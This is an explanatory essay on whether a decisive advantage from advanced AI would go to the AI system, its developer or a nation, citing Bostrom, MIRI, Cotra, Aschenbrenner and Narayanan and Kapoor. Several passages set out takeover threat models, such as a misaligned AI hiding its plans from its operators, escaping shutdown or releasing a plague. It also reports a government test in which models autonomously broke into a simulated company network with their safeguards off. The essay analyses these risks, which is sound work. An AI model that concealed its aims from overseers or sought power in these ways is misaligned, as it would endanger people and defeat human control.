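# Whether decisive advantage from advanced AI goes to the AI system, its developer or its nation

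## What decisive advantage means and who is said to gain it

In writing about advanced AI, a decisive advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder to overcome all rivals and dominate the world. Much thinking about AI policy rests on the expectation that the first AI to pull far ahead of the rest will bring such an advantage. People who share that expectation often disagree, without noticing, about who would hold the advantage. It could go to the AI system itself, to its developer, or to the developer's nation. The developer here means the company that trains and runs the system, including the people who direct the company.

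People easily shift from one of these answers to another. An essay on the site of the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, describes how anyone might gain a decisive advantage. It first describes a superintelligence crippling an adversary's command systems, then improving itself until "the lab or state that controls it" has a scientific lead that nobody can close. It then describes an American lab building the superintelligence and helping to lock in another American century. Within a few sentences, the holder of the advantage changes from the superintelligence to the lab or state controlling it, and then to the United States. The essay's author is sceptical of the whole idea and is relaying how people in Silicon Valley talk, so the confusion is probably theirs.

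### Bostrom's definition

The full term is "decisive strategic advantage". In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale traces the exact wording to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead that its technological and other advantages would be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This definition specifies how much power the holder must have, but not who the holder is. Here the holder is a project, which might belong to a firm or a government, but the holder changes between chapters of the book.

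It also sets a very high bar. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, points out that the notion is relative, since a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also depends on what rivals have. An AI system might give its holder a decisive advantage if nobody else had anything like it, but not if five other groups had its equal.

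The entry adds that domination may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy, because the holder may also need to be safe from attack, now and in the future. A terrorist group that killed most of humanity and died in the process would never have had a decisive advantage. Two nuclear powers also lack a decisive advantage over each other while each can retaliate after a first strike, which pimpale explains is why deterrence works. An aggressor with a decisive advantage would have to overcome that deterrence by killing the leaders who could order retaliation, destroying the weapons before anyone launches them, or shielding its own population well enough that retaliation no longer matters.

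An actor may have a decisive advantage but be unwilling to use it. On pimpale's account, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, and some senior officers wanted a preventive war while that was still true. President Eisenhower objected to the death toll: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Bostrom treats ability and willingness separately, but pimpale prefers to combine them, and counts an advantage as decisive only if the holder could, alone and with plausible political will, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. By this test, a plague that spares only a chosen few might give a terrorist group a decisive advantage but be useless to a democracy.

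The part about halting rivals improves on "world domination" because an observer could check it. Including willingness is less helpful for comparing holders. An AI system, a company's board and an elected government might have the same means but very different reasons to use them, and a single test that combines means and willingness doesn't show which of the two accounts for the result.

A decisive advantage might lead to what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, but a singleton need not be a world government in the ordinary sense. It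 could also be a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that everybody follows and enforces on everybody else. Such a machine could enforce only a few background rules and be practically invisible in daily life.

A singleton is one possible result of a decisive advantage. Bostrom thought a decisive lead in AI could plausibly produce one, because the leader could use its superiority to keep others from catching up, though it could also choose not to. A singleton could also form without anyone holding such a lead, for example if countries came to support one because they saw no other way out of arms races. Once formed, it might last forever, provided surveillance and other security technologies let it stop challengers from emerging.

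### First, ahead and largest

People sometimes infer a decisive advantage from facts that fall well short of one, most often from being first. The United States had the atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union followed in 1949, but whether the Americans could have ruled the world in between is still uncertain. KatjaGrace (2014) hosted an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 7*, where the question came up. One participant thought that a quick attack on Soviet cities, with more bombs to follow, could have been enough. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would hardly have crippled it. KatjaGrace added that the country might have been able to dominate the world, but a small group inside the bomb project could not easily have taken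 that power for itself. The physicists at Los Alamos were first in the same sense as the United States, but they did not gain an army by it.

Being ahead isn't enough either. In June 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra noted, in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable. One of these companies is presumably ahead at any given moment, and it dominates nobody. (Cotra expects the same few months to matter far more once AI greatly speeds up AI research.)

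A military lead can be large enough to decide a war and still fall short of Bostrom's definition. A decisive advantage in the full sense has to work against every rival, including those most able to retaliate. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. However, the coalition had defeated only one regional army, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal remained as dangerous as before.

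*Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. In the 2014 reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with taking over the world's resources.

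Another member of the group, diegocaleiro, objected that a project wouldn't have to outgrow the world economy if it could control a well-chosen piece of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano similarly allowed that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% of them if one resource, such as the capacity to do AI research, suddenly became much more valuable than everything else. But Christiano thought this unlikely, and dangerous only if it happened fast and took people by surprise.

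### Three stories about who wins

Two more terms are necessary before the stories make sense. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all mental work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, uses a stronger definition in MIRI's *The Problem*: AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. (With "military" in the definition, a good part of the way from intelligence to power is already covered before any argument starts.)

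A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Developers train a modern AI system on how it behaves instead of programming its goals directly. MIRI argues that this tends to produce goals that only roughly match the intended ones, much as evolution selected for humans who sought good nutrition and produced humans who like junk food.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the AI system itself would win. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they expect training to leave a superhuman AI with strange drives that it pursues persistently, taking resources that humans need. It could do this without malice, just as people destroy the habitat of orangutans without hating them. They think humanity's defeat is as safe to predict as a human player's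 loss to a strong chess program, even though nobody can predict the AI's methods or the program's moves. They expect the same result whoever builds the AI. Their thesis, which the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped quotes, applies to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet".

In Cotra's story, the winner is a company. A developer that is a few months ahead when AI takes over AI research could soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's, and then neither ordinary institutions nor rival AI could defend against them. Police and armed forces would have to rely on the company's own AI for protection from it. Or the company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten the American military. In a milder version, the company would make nearly all the sales in the market but would still have to obey the law. Goldstein and Salib (2026),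 in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, describe the argument for this outcome and reject it. According to the argument, training a leading AI system is expensive and answering a question is cheap, as with railroads, while more users bring more data, which leads to better models and then more users, as with social media.

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a state would gain the decisive advantage. A nation with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, would make decades of military progress in a few years, and could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. He sees the contest as one between China and a US-led alliance of democracies. He expects a government project to take over from companies by 2027 or 2028, and writes in a chapter summary on a Stanford Digital Economy Lab page (2024), "No startup can handle superintelligence."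 Once its victory was certain, the United States would offer China a settlement, with non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on the spread of the technology. In 2026 the developer Anthropic published a milder version, with two scenarios for 2028 in which the winner gains influence over the world's norms and rules for AI.

| Holder | Over whom | What counts as having won |
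|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI system | All of humanity, including the AI's developer | People can no longer stop the AI, and it puts the world's resources to its own ends |
| A developer | Rival companies, then governments, including its own | No government can defend itself against the company's AI; in the market version, the company merely has nearly all sales |
| A nation | All other states | It can disarm any rival, including a nuclear one, at little cost, and can set the terms of peace |

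The stories differ most plainly in the middle column. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a third contest, between AI and people in general, in which winning either of Ferguson's races is no help.

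### Whether people keep control

Underneath all this is a disagreement about whether humans can control a superintelligence. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted the public statements of experts into camps. What they call the extinction doctrine holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence. Their dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build it will overpower everyone else, and it depends on the operators being able to keep the system under control. The two camps largely agree about the pace of progress. They even agree that a superintelligence would escape if its builders had not first solved the alignment problem, the technical problem of making an AI act on its operators' goals. They differ on whether a solution will come in time. (A third camp, the replacement doctrine, expects AI to take over a great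 deal of human work without letting any one actor prevail over all the others. On that view there is no holder.)

An AI system can gain a decisive advantage only if human control of it fails. Having the wrong goals is not enough if people can still switch it off. A company or nation can gain the advantage through an AI only if control holds, because the AI's capabilities count as theirs only as long as it follows their instructions.

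Sorting by control, however, still groups companies with nations. Amadori and colleagues use the term "first actor". To support the idea that a small lead can become permanent, they cite a claim by Aschenbrenner about rival states, specifically China, and one by Anthropic about competing firms. In a pitch deck, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

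Neither Aschenbrenner nor Cotra assumes that people will be able to control advanced AI. Situational Awareness argues that a large enough lead would give the United States time to secure that control. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months during the race to make sure its systems were under control, but a two-month lead would be too short. Cotra thinks severe misalignment is a real possibility, and adds that the situation would be extremely precarious even without it. Better methods for making AI obey would make it less likely that the AI itself gains the advantage. They would also remove an obstacle to a developer or nation gaining it, and they would not determine whom the AI obeys. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra worries about, among other cases, a government that runs on AI trained to follow a chief executive's orders instead of the ordinary chain of command.

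## The argument from superior intelligence to decisive power

All three stories about who wins rest on the same argument, and it is easiest to inspect with the winner's name left out. Call the holder H. The argument then has five premises:

1. Lead: somebody gets AI that is clearly better than everyone else's.
2. Growth: the lead grows, or at least lasts long enough to be useful.
3. Conversion: superior AI gives H power over rivals who resist.
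4. Command: H decides what the AI does.
5. Retention: nobody inside or outside can take the advantage away from H.

If all five premises are true, H has a decisive advantage. H does not appear in the premises about lead and growth, which are only about AI systems. An observer could find that the best AI is a year ahead of the next best, and that the gap is widening, without knowing who owns the two systems or whether anyone controls them. The observer does have to choose which runner-up to measure the lead against. If three American companies are level with one another and a year ahead of every company in China, the United States has a lead over China, but none of the three companies has a lead over the other two. Once the observer has chosen a runner-up, people who disagree completely about the winner can still agree about the gap between the systems.

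Conversion, command and retention each become a new claim when a new name goes in for H.

| Premise | H is an AI system | H is a developer | H is a nation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Software with no property or army of its own gets the means to overpower people | A company with money and customers gets the means to defy governments | A state makes its armed forces so much better that no other state can resist them |
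| Command | The AI acts on its own goals and not on anyone's instructions | The AI obeys the company's leaders, even against the state's wishes | The government can direct an AI that a company probably built |
| Retention | People and other AI systems cannot shut it down or retrain it | The state cannot seize the company, and insiders cannot take the AI or oust the leaders | Rival states cannot copy or destroy the AI, and nobody overthrows the government |

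Command changes the most, since a company or a nation needs the AI to obey and an AI system needs to have stopped obeying.

The argument is valid only if H stays the same from conversion through to retention, and this is easy to get wrong. Someone might claim conversion for a nation (superior AI would make the American armed forces unbeatable), command for a developer (a company's engineers can get their AI to do as they ask) and retention for an AI system (nobody could switch off a superintelligence that didn't want to be switched off). All three claims could be true without anybody having a decisive advantage.

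The argument that superior intelligence converts into power also needs a definition of power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining it as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". Capability is what an AI system can do when somebody gives it a task and the means to do it. A very capable system could have no power, for instance if it runs on one locked computer and answers questions about chemistry.

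Stead and Hobbs distinguish between acquiring power, using it to disempower most people, and entrenching the result. The five premises leave out the middle step, since a holder of decisive advantage might leave everyone else alone. Some of the routes to power that Stead and Hobbs list need more than AI. For example, a government might combine AI with its existing security apparatus, in which case testing the AI alone would not show how much power the government has.

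### Why humans dominate other animals

The simplest argument that superior intelligence leads to decisive power compares humans with other animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do with their forests. On this argument, humans came to dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent, so anything much more intelligent than humans would come to dominate humans.

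Even if the argument works, it supports a decisive advantage only for the AI system, because it compares that system with humanity as a whole. A company that owns a superintelligence is still a group of people, and the comparison between humans and chimpanzees offers no precedent for a less intelligent group owning a more intelligent being. Wars between states are a better precedent for a nation's advantage, and they suggest that a side can win without being more intelligent than its opponent. The coalition beat Iraq in 1991 with better weapons, not cleverer soldiers. Those weapons were a product of intelligence, but mostly that of other people working over many decades.

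*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) makes a similar objection to the argument from animals. It compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Intelligence produced most of Bob's power, but very little of that intelligence was his own. It belonged to the people who lived between Alice's time and his and passed on what they had learned. Bob also benefits from banks and instant messages, which allow coordination on a scale that Alice could never have reached through occasional meetings of tribes.

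If that's right, we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to have technology somewhat better than humanity's. Grace argues that matching a society's achievements takes something the size of a society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, who was about as clever as people get, worked on it.

Grace also collects cases in which the cleverer party has not taken over. Elephants do not rule gnats. People with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the club for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Grace doubts the objection that humans are too similar in intelligence for such comparisons to show much, because the range of human skill can be wide. Computers played chess at amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. Still, these comparisons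 are the weakest part of the case. Elephants have no reason to rule gnats, which have nothing they want, and a modest income gain from a modest difference in intelligence among humans is poor evidence about the effect of a very large difference between two kinds of mind.

The objection about shared knowledge is stronger, but Grace concedes that it may not change the outcome. AI systems can read most of what humanity has written down, and Grace guesses that they will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. There may also be many of them. Grace thinks a few systems that together equal von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems that together equal a million human civilizations probably could. A claim about intelligence alone is therefore incomplete, because the amount of AI labour matters as well as how clever each system is.

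An AI system may still lack a position in society. A modern person's power depends heavily on being a citizen, having a job, owning things and having other people listen. Humans might give AI systems none of this, particularly if they cannot check what goals the systems have. If an AI does brilliant work and its owners collect the payment, the owners gain power rather than the AI. Grace offers this as a reason to doubt that AI systems would gradually accumulate power. It is a good reason, but the developer would still gain that power.

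Grace's essay also applies the argument to corporations. They pursue goals that don't match everyone else's, and they can do things far beyond any individual. By the same reasoning they should have destroyed the world, but they haven't. A defender of the argument can reply that a corporation thinks only as fast as its employees and needs their cooperation, so people can restrain it from within. That seems right, but it means the argument depends on speed, unity and freedom from human staff as well as intelligence. A company that replaced most of its staff with AI would also lose some of those restraints.

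### Capability without power

Grace was replying to an argument about AI systems taking over. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and object to reasoning from "intelligence" at all. In their abstract (quoted by the blogger Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), they call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery" concepts and propose dividing intelligence into capability and power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. This definition is broader than Weber's, since an environment need not contain anyone who resists.

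Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they treat whether power follows as a separate question. They argue that human power came from tools, and that modern people would look superintelligent to their distant ancestors because of their tools rather than their brains. Since they see AI as another tool, they think an AI system should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which the AI is the more intelligent of the two.

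A later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), restates the thesis in terms of a long causal chain from what AI can do to what happens in society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Many of the limits on an AI system's power, such as needing permission to run a hospital, lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. That is why Narayanan and Kapoor say so little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

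They also doubt that AI will leave humans far behind at most tasks. In the slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between kinds of limits on human performance. Chess players are limited by computation, which machines have in abundance, while medical researchers lack knowledge that faster thinking can't supply, such as the results of a trial that nobody has run. He argues that most tasks are not like chess. In their essay, he and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

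The blogger Scott Alexander replied that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for accurate forecasts, so there's no reason to think people are close to the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed their point, because they do not think biology fixes human ability. They argue that better data, training and tools improve human forecasters, and that AI will be among the tools.

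The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the sharper objection that this comparison guarantees its own result. If the unit is always a human plus AI, any improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the human. Chess shows that the human's contribution can still disappear. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer and argued for years that they beat the best computers playing alone, but by about 2013 the human had nothing to add.

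The essay also disputes the predictions. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public and were about 20% behind the best human forecasters, with parity likely by mid-2027 if the trend continued. In a 2025 experiment, a version of GPT-4 that had personal information about its opponents was usually more persuasive than humans in one-to-one debates. (Winning a debate is easier than getting people to act against their own interests, so the persuasion result is only partial evidence against the prediction.)

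Even if the critics won all of these arguments about capability, they would not have shown that superior intelligence leads to power. *AI is Not Normal Technology* responds to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's objection that the most powerful people in the world aren't the smartest. The essay agrees, but replies that powerful people still get access to intelligence by hiring physicists. On this view, intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient. People also need courage and goals, but a computer doesn't need courage, people will give it goals, and it could do its own hiring.

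The example of the physicists fits a government or company whose AI obeys it better than it fits an AI that hires people. A president who hires physicists gains power because they work for the president, and they may gain very little themselves. An AI that hires people would first have to get the money and would have to hide what it was doing from whoever runs it.

The human-plus-AI unit has a similar problem. It makes sense to credit people with their AI's capabilities as long as the AI does what they ask. If it stops obeying them, they can no longer rely on those capabilities and may have to contend with the AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison therefore assumes that humans control the AI, and can't be used as evidence for that assumption. They defend it separately, arguing that people can keep AI under control even without first aligning its goals, and that doing so isn't especially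 hard.

The comparison also does not specify which people have the AI. If one company keeps a far better system to itself, everyone else has worse AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do see a danger here. In the slides, they tell the audience to worry about unchecked capitalism instead of superintelligence, and warn that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power. Their distinction between capability and power is therefore a much better argument against an AI system gaining a decisive advantage than against a developer or a nation gaining one.

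### Breaking into a simulated company

Whether an AI's capability can overcome limits outside the AI is partly an empirical question. Computer security is a good place to look, since a well-protected network is such a limit. On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published the results of such a test. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the aim was to find out whether AI models could discover and exploit a way into a realistic company network by themselves, when nobody had deliberately left one open.

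The network was a simulation called Zero Energy. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months building and securing it with a specialist firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then compromised it in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the quickest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. The institute's chief executive had expected the network to hold out much longer.

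This result is very strong evidence of capability. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that no model had completed a simulated attack on even a small, weakly defended network until April. The result also counts against a simple version of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. Zero Energy's protections were outside the models, and better models got through them where a worse one could not, so more capable models can overcome at least some external limits.

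The test provides much less evidence about power over people who resist. The network was well secured, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main qualifications: no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the model's safeguards against misuse were off. A security team might have noticed the intruder and disconnected it, but an attack that can finish in five hours could easily be over before anyone looks. The test can't show which is more likely.

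It also matters who wanted the break-in. The institute chose the target and set the models to work, and the company they took control of was fictional. If the company had been real, the technical record of the attack might look much the same whether a spy agency had ordered it, OpenAI's management had ordered it, or the AI had acted for itself. But a spy agency would have analysts waiting for the stolen files and a state to protect it from prosecution. Managers who gave the order would be committing a serious crime and could be prosecuted. An AI acting for itself would still need a way to use the files without its developer finding out.

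Rivals also have AI. In early November the head of the National Cyber Security Centre warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks, but also said AI was helping defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project behind the widely used Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

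Three weeks later the agency did report a marked rise, dating from September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers relied largely on cheap models that anyone can download or on illegally resold access to others, and every weakness they exploited was already known. They did well with AI far weaker than the best because their victims had neglected basic security. How much power a capability brings depends a good deal on how well prepared the other side is, which a test of the AI alone can't measure.

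### Whether takeover capabilities transfer

The best case for treating the three arguments as one is in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges 2026), published in the newsletter of the research group Forethought. Torges argues that whatever capabilities would let a misaligned AI take over the world could let people do the same if they controlled an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what they intend.

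The reasoning behind Torges's claim is hard to fault as far as it goes. If an AI could invent a decisive weapon for itself, it could invent the same weapon on request. The people instructing it would also have bank accounts, buildings and friends, which a rogue AI would lack. So anyone who believes that a misaligned AI could overpower humanity from inside a data centre should take seriously the idea that a company's leaders could do it with an obedient one. Many people who worry about one of these possibilities dismiss the other, which is harder to justify given this argument.

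Proof that AI would make the American military unbeatable would be weak evidence that an AI system or its developer could gain decisive power. A nation already has armed forces, so AI only has to improve them. An AI system or a company would have to build a force, capture one or find a way to win without one. Much of the evidence about military AI therefore applies only to nations.

Legal standing does not come with capability either. A company can own data centres, sign contracts and hire people openly, while an AI system would have to act through somebody else or in secret. But the law that lets a company do these things also lets a government inspect, restrict or take over the company. Torges thinks company leaders are less likely than heads of government to end up in control, mainly because their home government could notice the company's growing power and stop it. Legal limits constrain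 a government less, because it writes its own country's laws and its foreign rivals would not rely on lawsuits to stop it.

Some plans for taking over work only if nobody sees them coming. A misaligned AI might be better placed to carry out such a plan than its developer. It might already be doing ordinary work inside thousands of organisations, and it wouldn't need to tell any human about the plan. A company's leaders would have to worry about employees who talk, and foreign spies constantly watch large states. Torges expects that an autocracy trying to overtake the democracies might run into export controls, cyberattacks and heavier investment by its rivals. But the AI has to hide its plan from the people who run it and can read its output, a problem company leaders don't have. A plan that depends on surprise could therefore be available to one holder but not another, even with the same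 AI.

The biggest problem with applying the same argument to AIs and humans is that they may differ in what they are willing to do to win. A misaligned AI that had no use for people could release a plague that killed nearly everyone. The same plague would be useless to a company or a government, except perhaps as a threat, because its leaders and everyone they care about would be among the dead. Eisenhower had the means for a preventive war but did not want one. Some of the ways an AI might win are not open to humans, so even the inference from AI to humans has exceptions.

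Leaders would need people such as officers and engineers to carry out the plan, and those people can refuse. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state and company bosses have always depended on such people, but they expect that loyal AI systems could replace these subordinates. Torges takes that loyalty for granted by assuming that the AI does what its controllers intend, which includes following orders to seize power as well as orders to cure diseases. A developer could instead train its AI to refuse to help anyone take over, including the developer's own management. Even if that AI were capable of taking over the world, its developer would be no closer to doing so unless somebody retrained it.

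## How a lead in AI arises, grows or disappears

An AI developer can get ahead for ordinary reasons, such as having more computer chips or a good idea that nobody else has had. Companies in every industry gain and lose leads like this. People who expect a lead in AI to grow until nobody can catch up usually expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research.

### Recursive self-improvement

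OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the work that AI would have to take over. Researchers think of a change that might improve a model. They write tests to measure whether it does, build the software to try it at scale, and watch the training for bugs and bad behaviour. If the change works, they add it to the main training run for one of the company's models. A failure at any step can hold up all the others.

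If the next model can do some of this work, researchers get through the steps faster, so the model after that arrives sooner and can do a larger share. This has already begun in a weak sense, since AI now writes code and monitors experiments for the people who build AI. In the strong sense, AI would do every step, including choosing what to work on, and progress would no longer have to wait for people to think. OpenAI reported in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. People at the company still set the priorities, but OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

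Speeding up researchers doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. A system's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it, multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use that power. Researchers improve only the algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, then for overall progress to go twice as fast, the algorithms have to improve about two and a half to three times as fast. (If each factor used to supply half of the progress, the algorithms now have to supply three halves, which is triple their old contribution.)

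Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important, so that

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the output with the same chips then takes nine times the labour. Researchers also find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra roughly estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress requires about ten times as much research labour. No company could hire that many researchers, but a company can multiply its AI labour much faster than its staff. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the AI work used by OpenAI's researchers, valued at market prices, has recently been doubling about every month.

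### What a three-month lead is worth

Cotra's June essay in Planned Obsolescence gives no figures for how much more a few months' lead would matter once AI research speeds up, but the arithmetic is short:

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(months ahead ÷ months per doubling)

If capability doubles every six months, a company that is three months ahead of its rival is half a doubling ahead, and its AI is 1.4 times as capable. If progress then becomes ten times faster, capability doubles about every 18 days. A three-month lead is then five doublings, which makes the leader's AI 32 times as capable as its rival's.

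| Pace of progress | Time to double | What a three-month lead amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 6 months | 1.4 times the follower's capability |
| Twice as fast | 3 months | 2 times |
| Ten times as fast | 0.6 months | 32 times |

Real figures fit the top of the table fairly well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. By that measure, the best closed models, which people can use only through their developers, are about 4.4 months ahead of the best models that anyone can download. The closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. If task length doubled ten times as fast, the same 4.4-month lead would mean tasks 256 times as long.

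The example assumes a measure of capability that can meaningfully double, as task length can but most test scores can't. It also assumes that the follower stays exactly three months behind, speeding up as soon as its own AI reaches the level at which the leader sped up. The gap, measured as a ratio, then widens from 1.4 to 32 in the three months after the leader speeds up and stops widening once both companies are moving at the faster pace. Amadori and colleagues describe a stronger claim, that once AI automates its own research any gap can only grow, and at an ever faster rate. With a three-month lag, the ratio keeps growing only if the pace keeps rising.

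Diminishing returns could undo the effect. Suppose the tenfold pace lasts one month, after which the leader has used up the easy improvements and capability again doubles every six months. The leader's AI is then four times as capable as the follower's. It stays that far ahead for two months, until the follower starts making the same easy improvements. By the end of the fourth month, the ratio is back to 1.4. Whether the larger lead mattered would depend on what the leader could do with it while it lasted.

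A shortage of computing power could prevent the burst from happening. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, points out that a team can now write and debug its experiments in hours instead of days but still has to wait for a cluster of chips to run them on. Even free and instant coding can at most double the output if half of the work is something other than coding and nothing can substitute for it, a limit raised in a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect a runaway lead answer that AI could also speed up chip design and production. Even if it could, chip factories take years to build, and a three-month lead in AI research would not obviously carry over to construction.

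Scarce chips also affect who stays ahead. If every leading company had as much AI labour as it could use, the one with the most chips could test the most ideas. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes how a company with better AI earns more revenue, which it can spend on more computing power. A lead could grow this way without recursive self-improvement. However, the best-funded company may not have the best AI today, so buying more computing power could also help a rich follower overtake the leader.

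### One project or the whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated much of this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected one project's AI to start improving its own design and outpace the rest of the world, possibly within weeks or less. On this view, a few deep insights about intelligence could be worth more than everything the project's rivals had, and the AI would have little need to trade. Hanson thought that progress comes from many small innovations, scattered among people and firms who buy, sell and copy them. The whole economy might then grow far faster, as it did after the arrival of farming and again after that of industry, but no single project would outgrow everyone else.

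Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could bring very fast change, but disagreed about whether the sources of progress would stay inside one project. Yudkowsky's view implies fairly directly that the AI itself would gain a decisive advantage, whereas in Hanson's view the leader depends on its suppliers and competitors throughout.

In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a decisive advantage does not require a sudden jump. In a "soft takeoff", AI transforms the economy over several years and many projects take part. One project could still be some months or a couple of years ahead, as leading companies and countries often are in other technologies. If a year by then brings as much progress as a decade used to, a one-year lead would put that project as far ahead as a ten-year lead once did. This is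 the same arithmetic as in the table, applied to technology in general. Hanson could therefore have been right that change would be gradual but wrong that nobody would get far ahead. However, Kokotajlo's argument requires the leader to stay the same number of months ahead while everything speeds up, and Hanson's point about copying and trade is a reason to doubt that it could.

### How much AI speeds up AI research today

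On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published figures on its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps without constant direction. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), the agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what the agents are good at.

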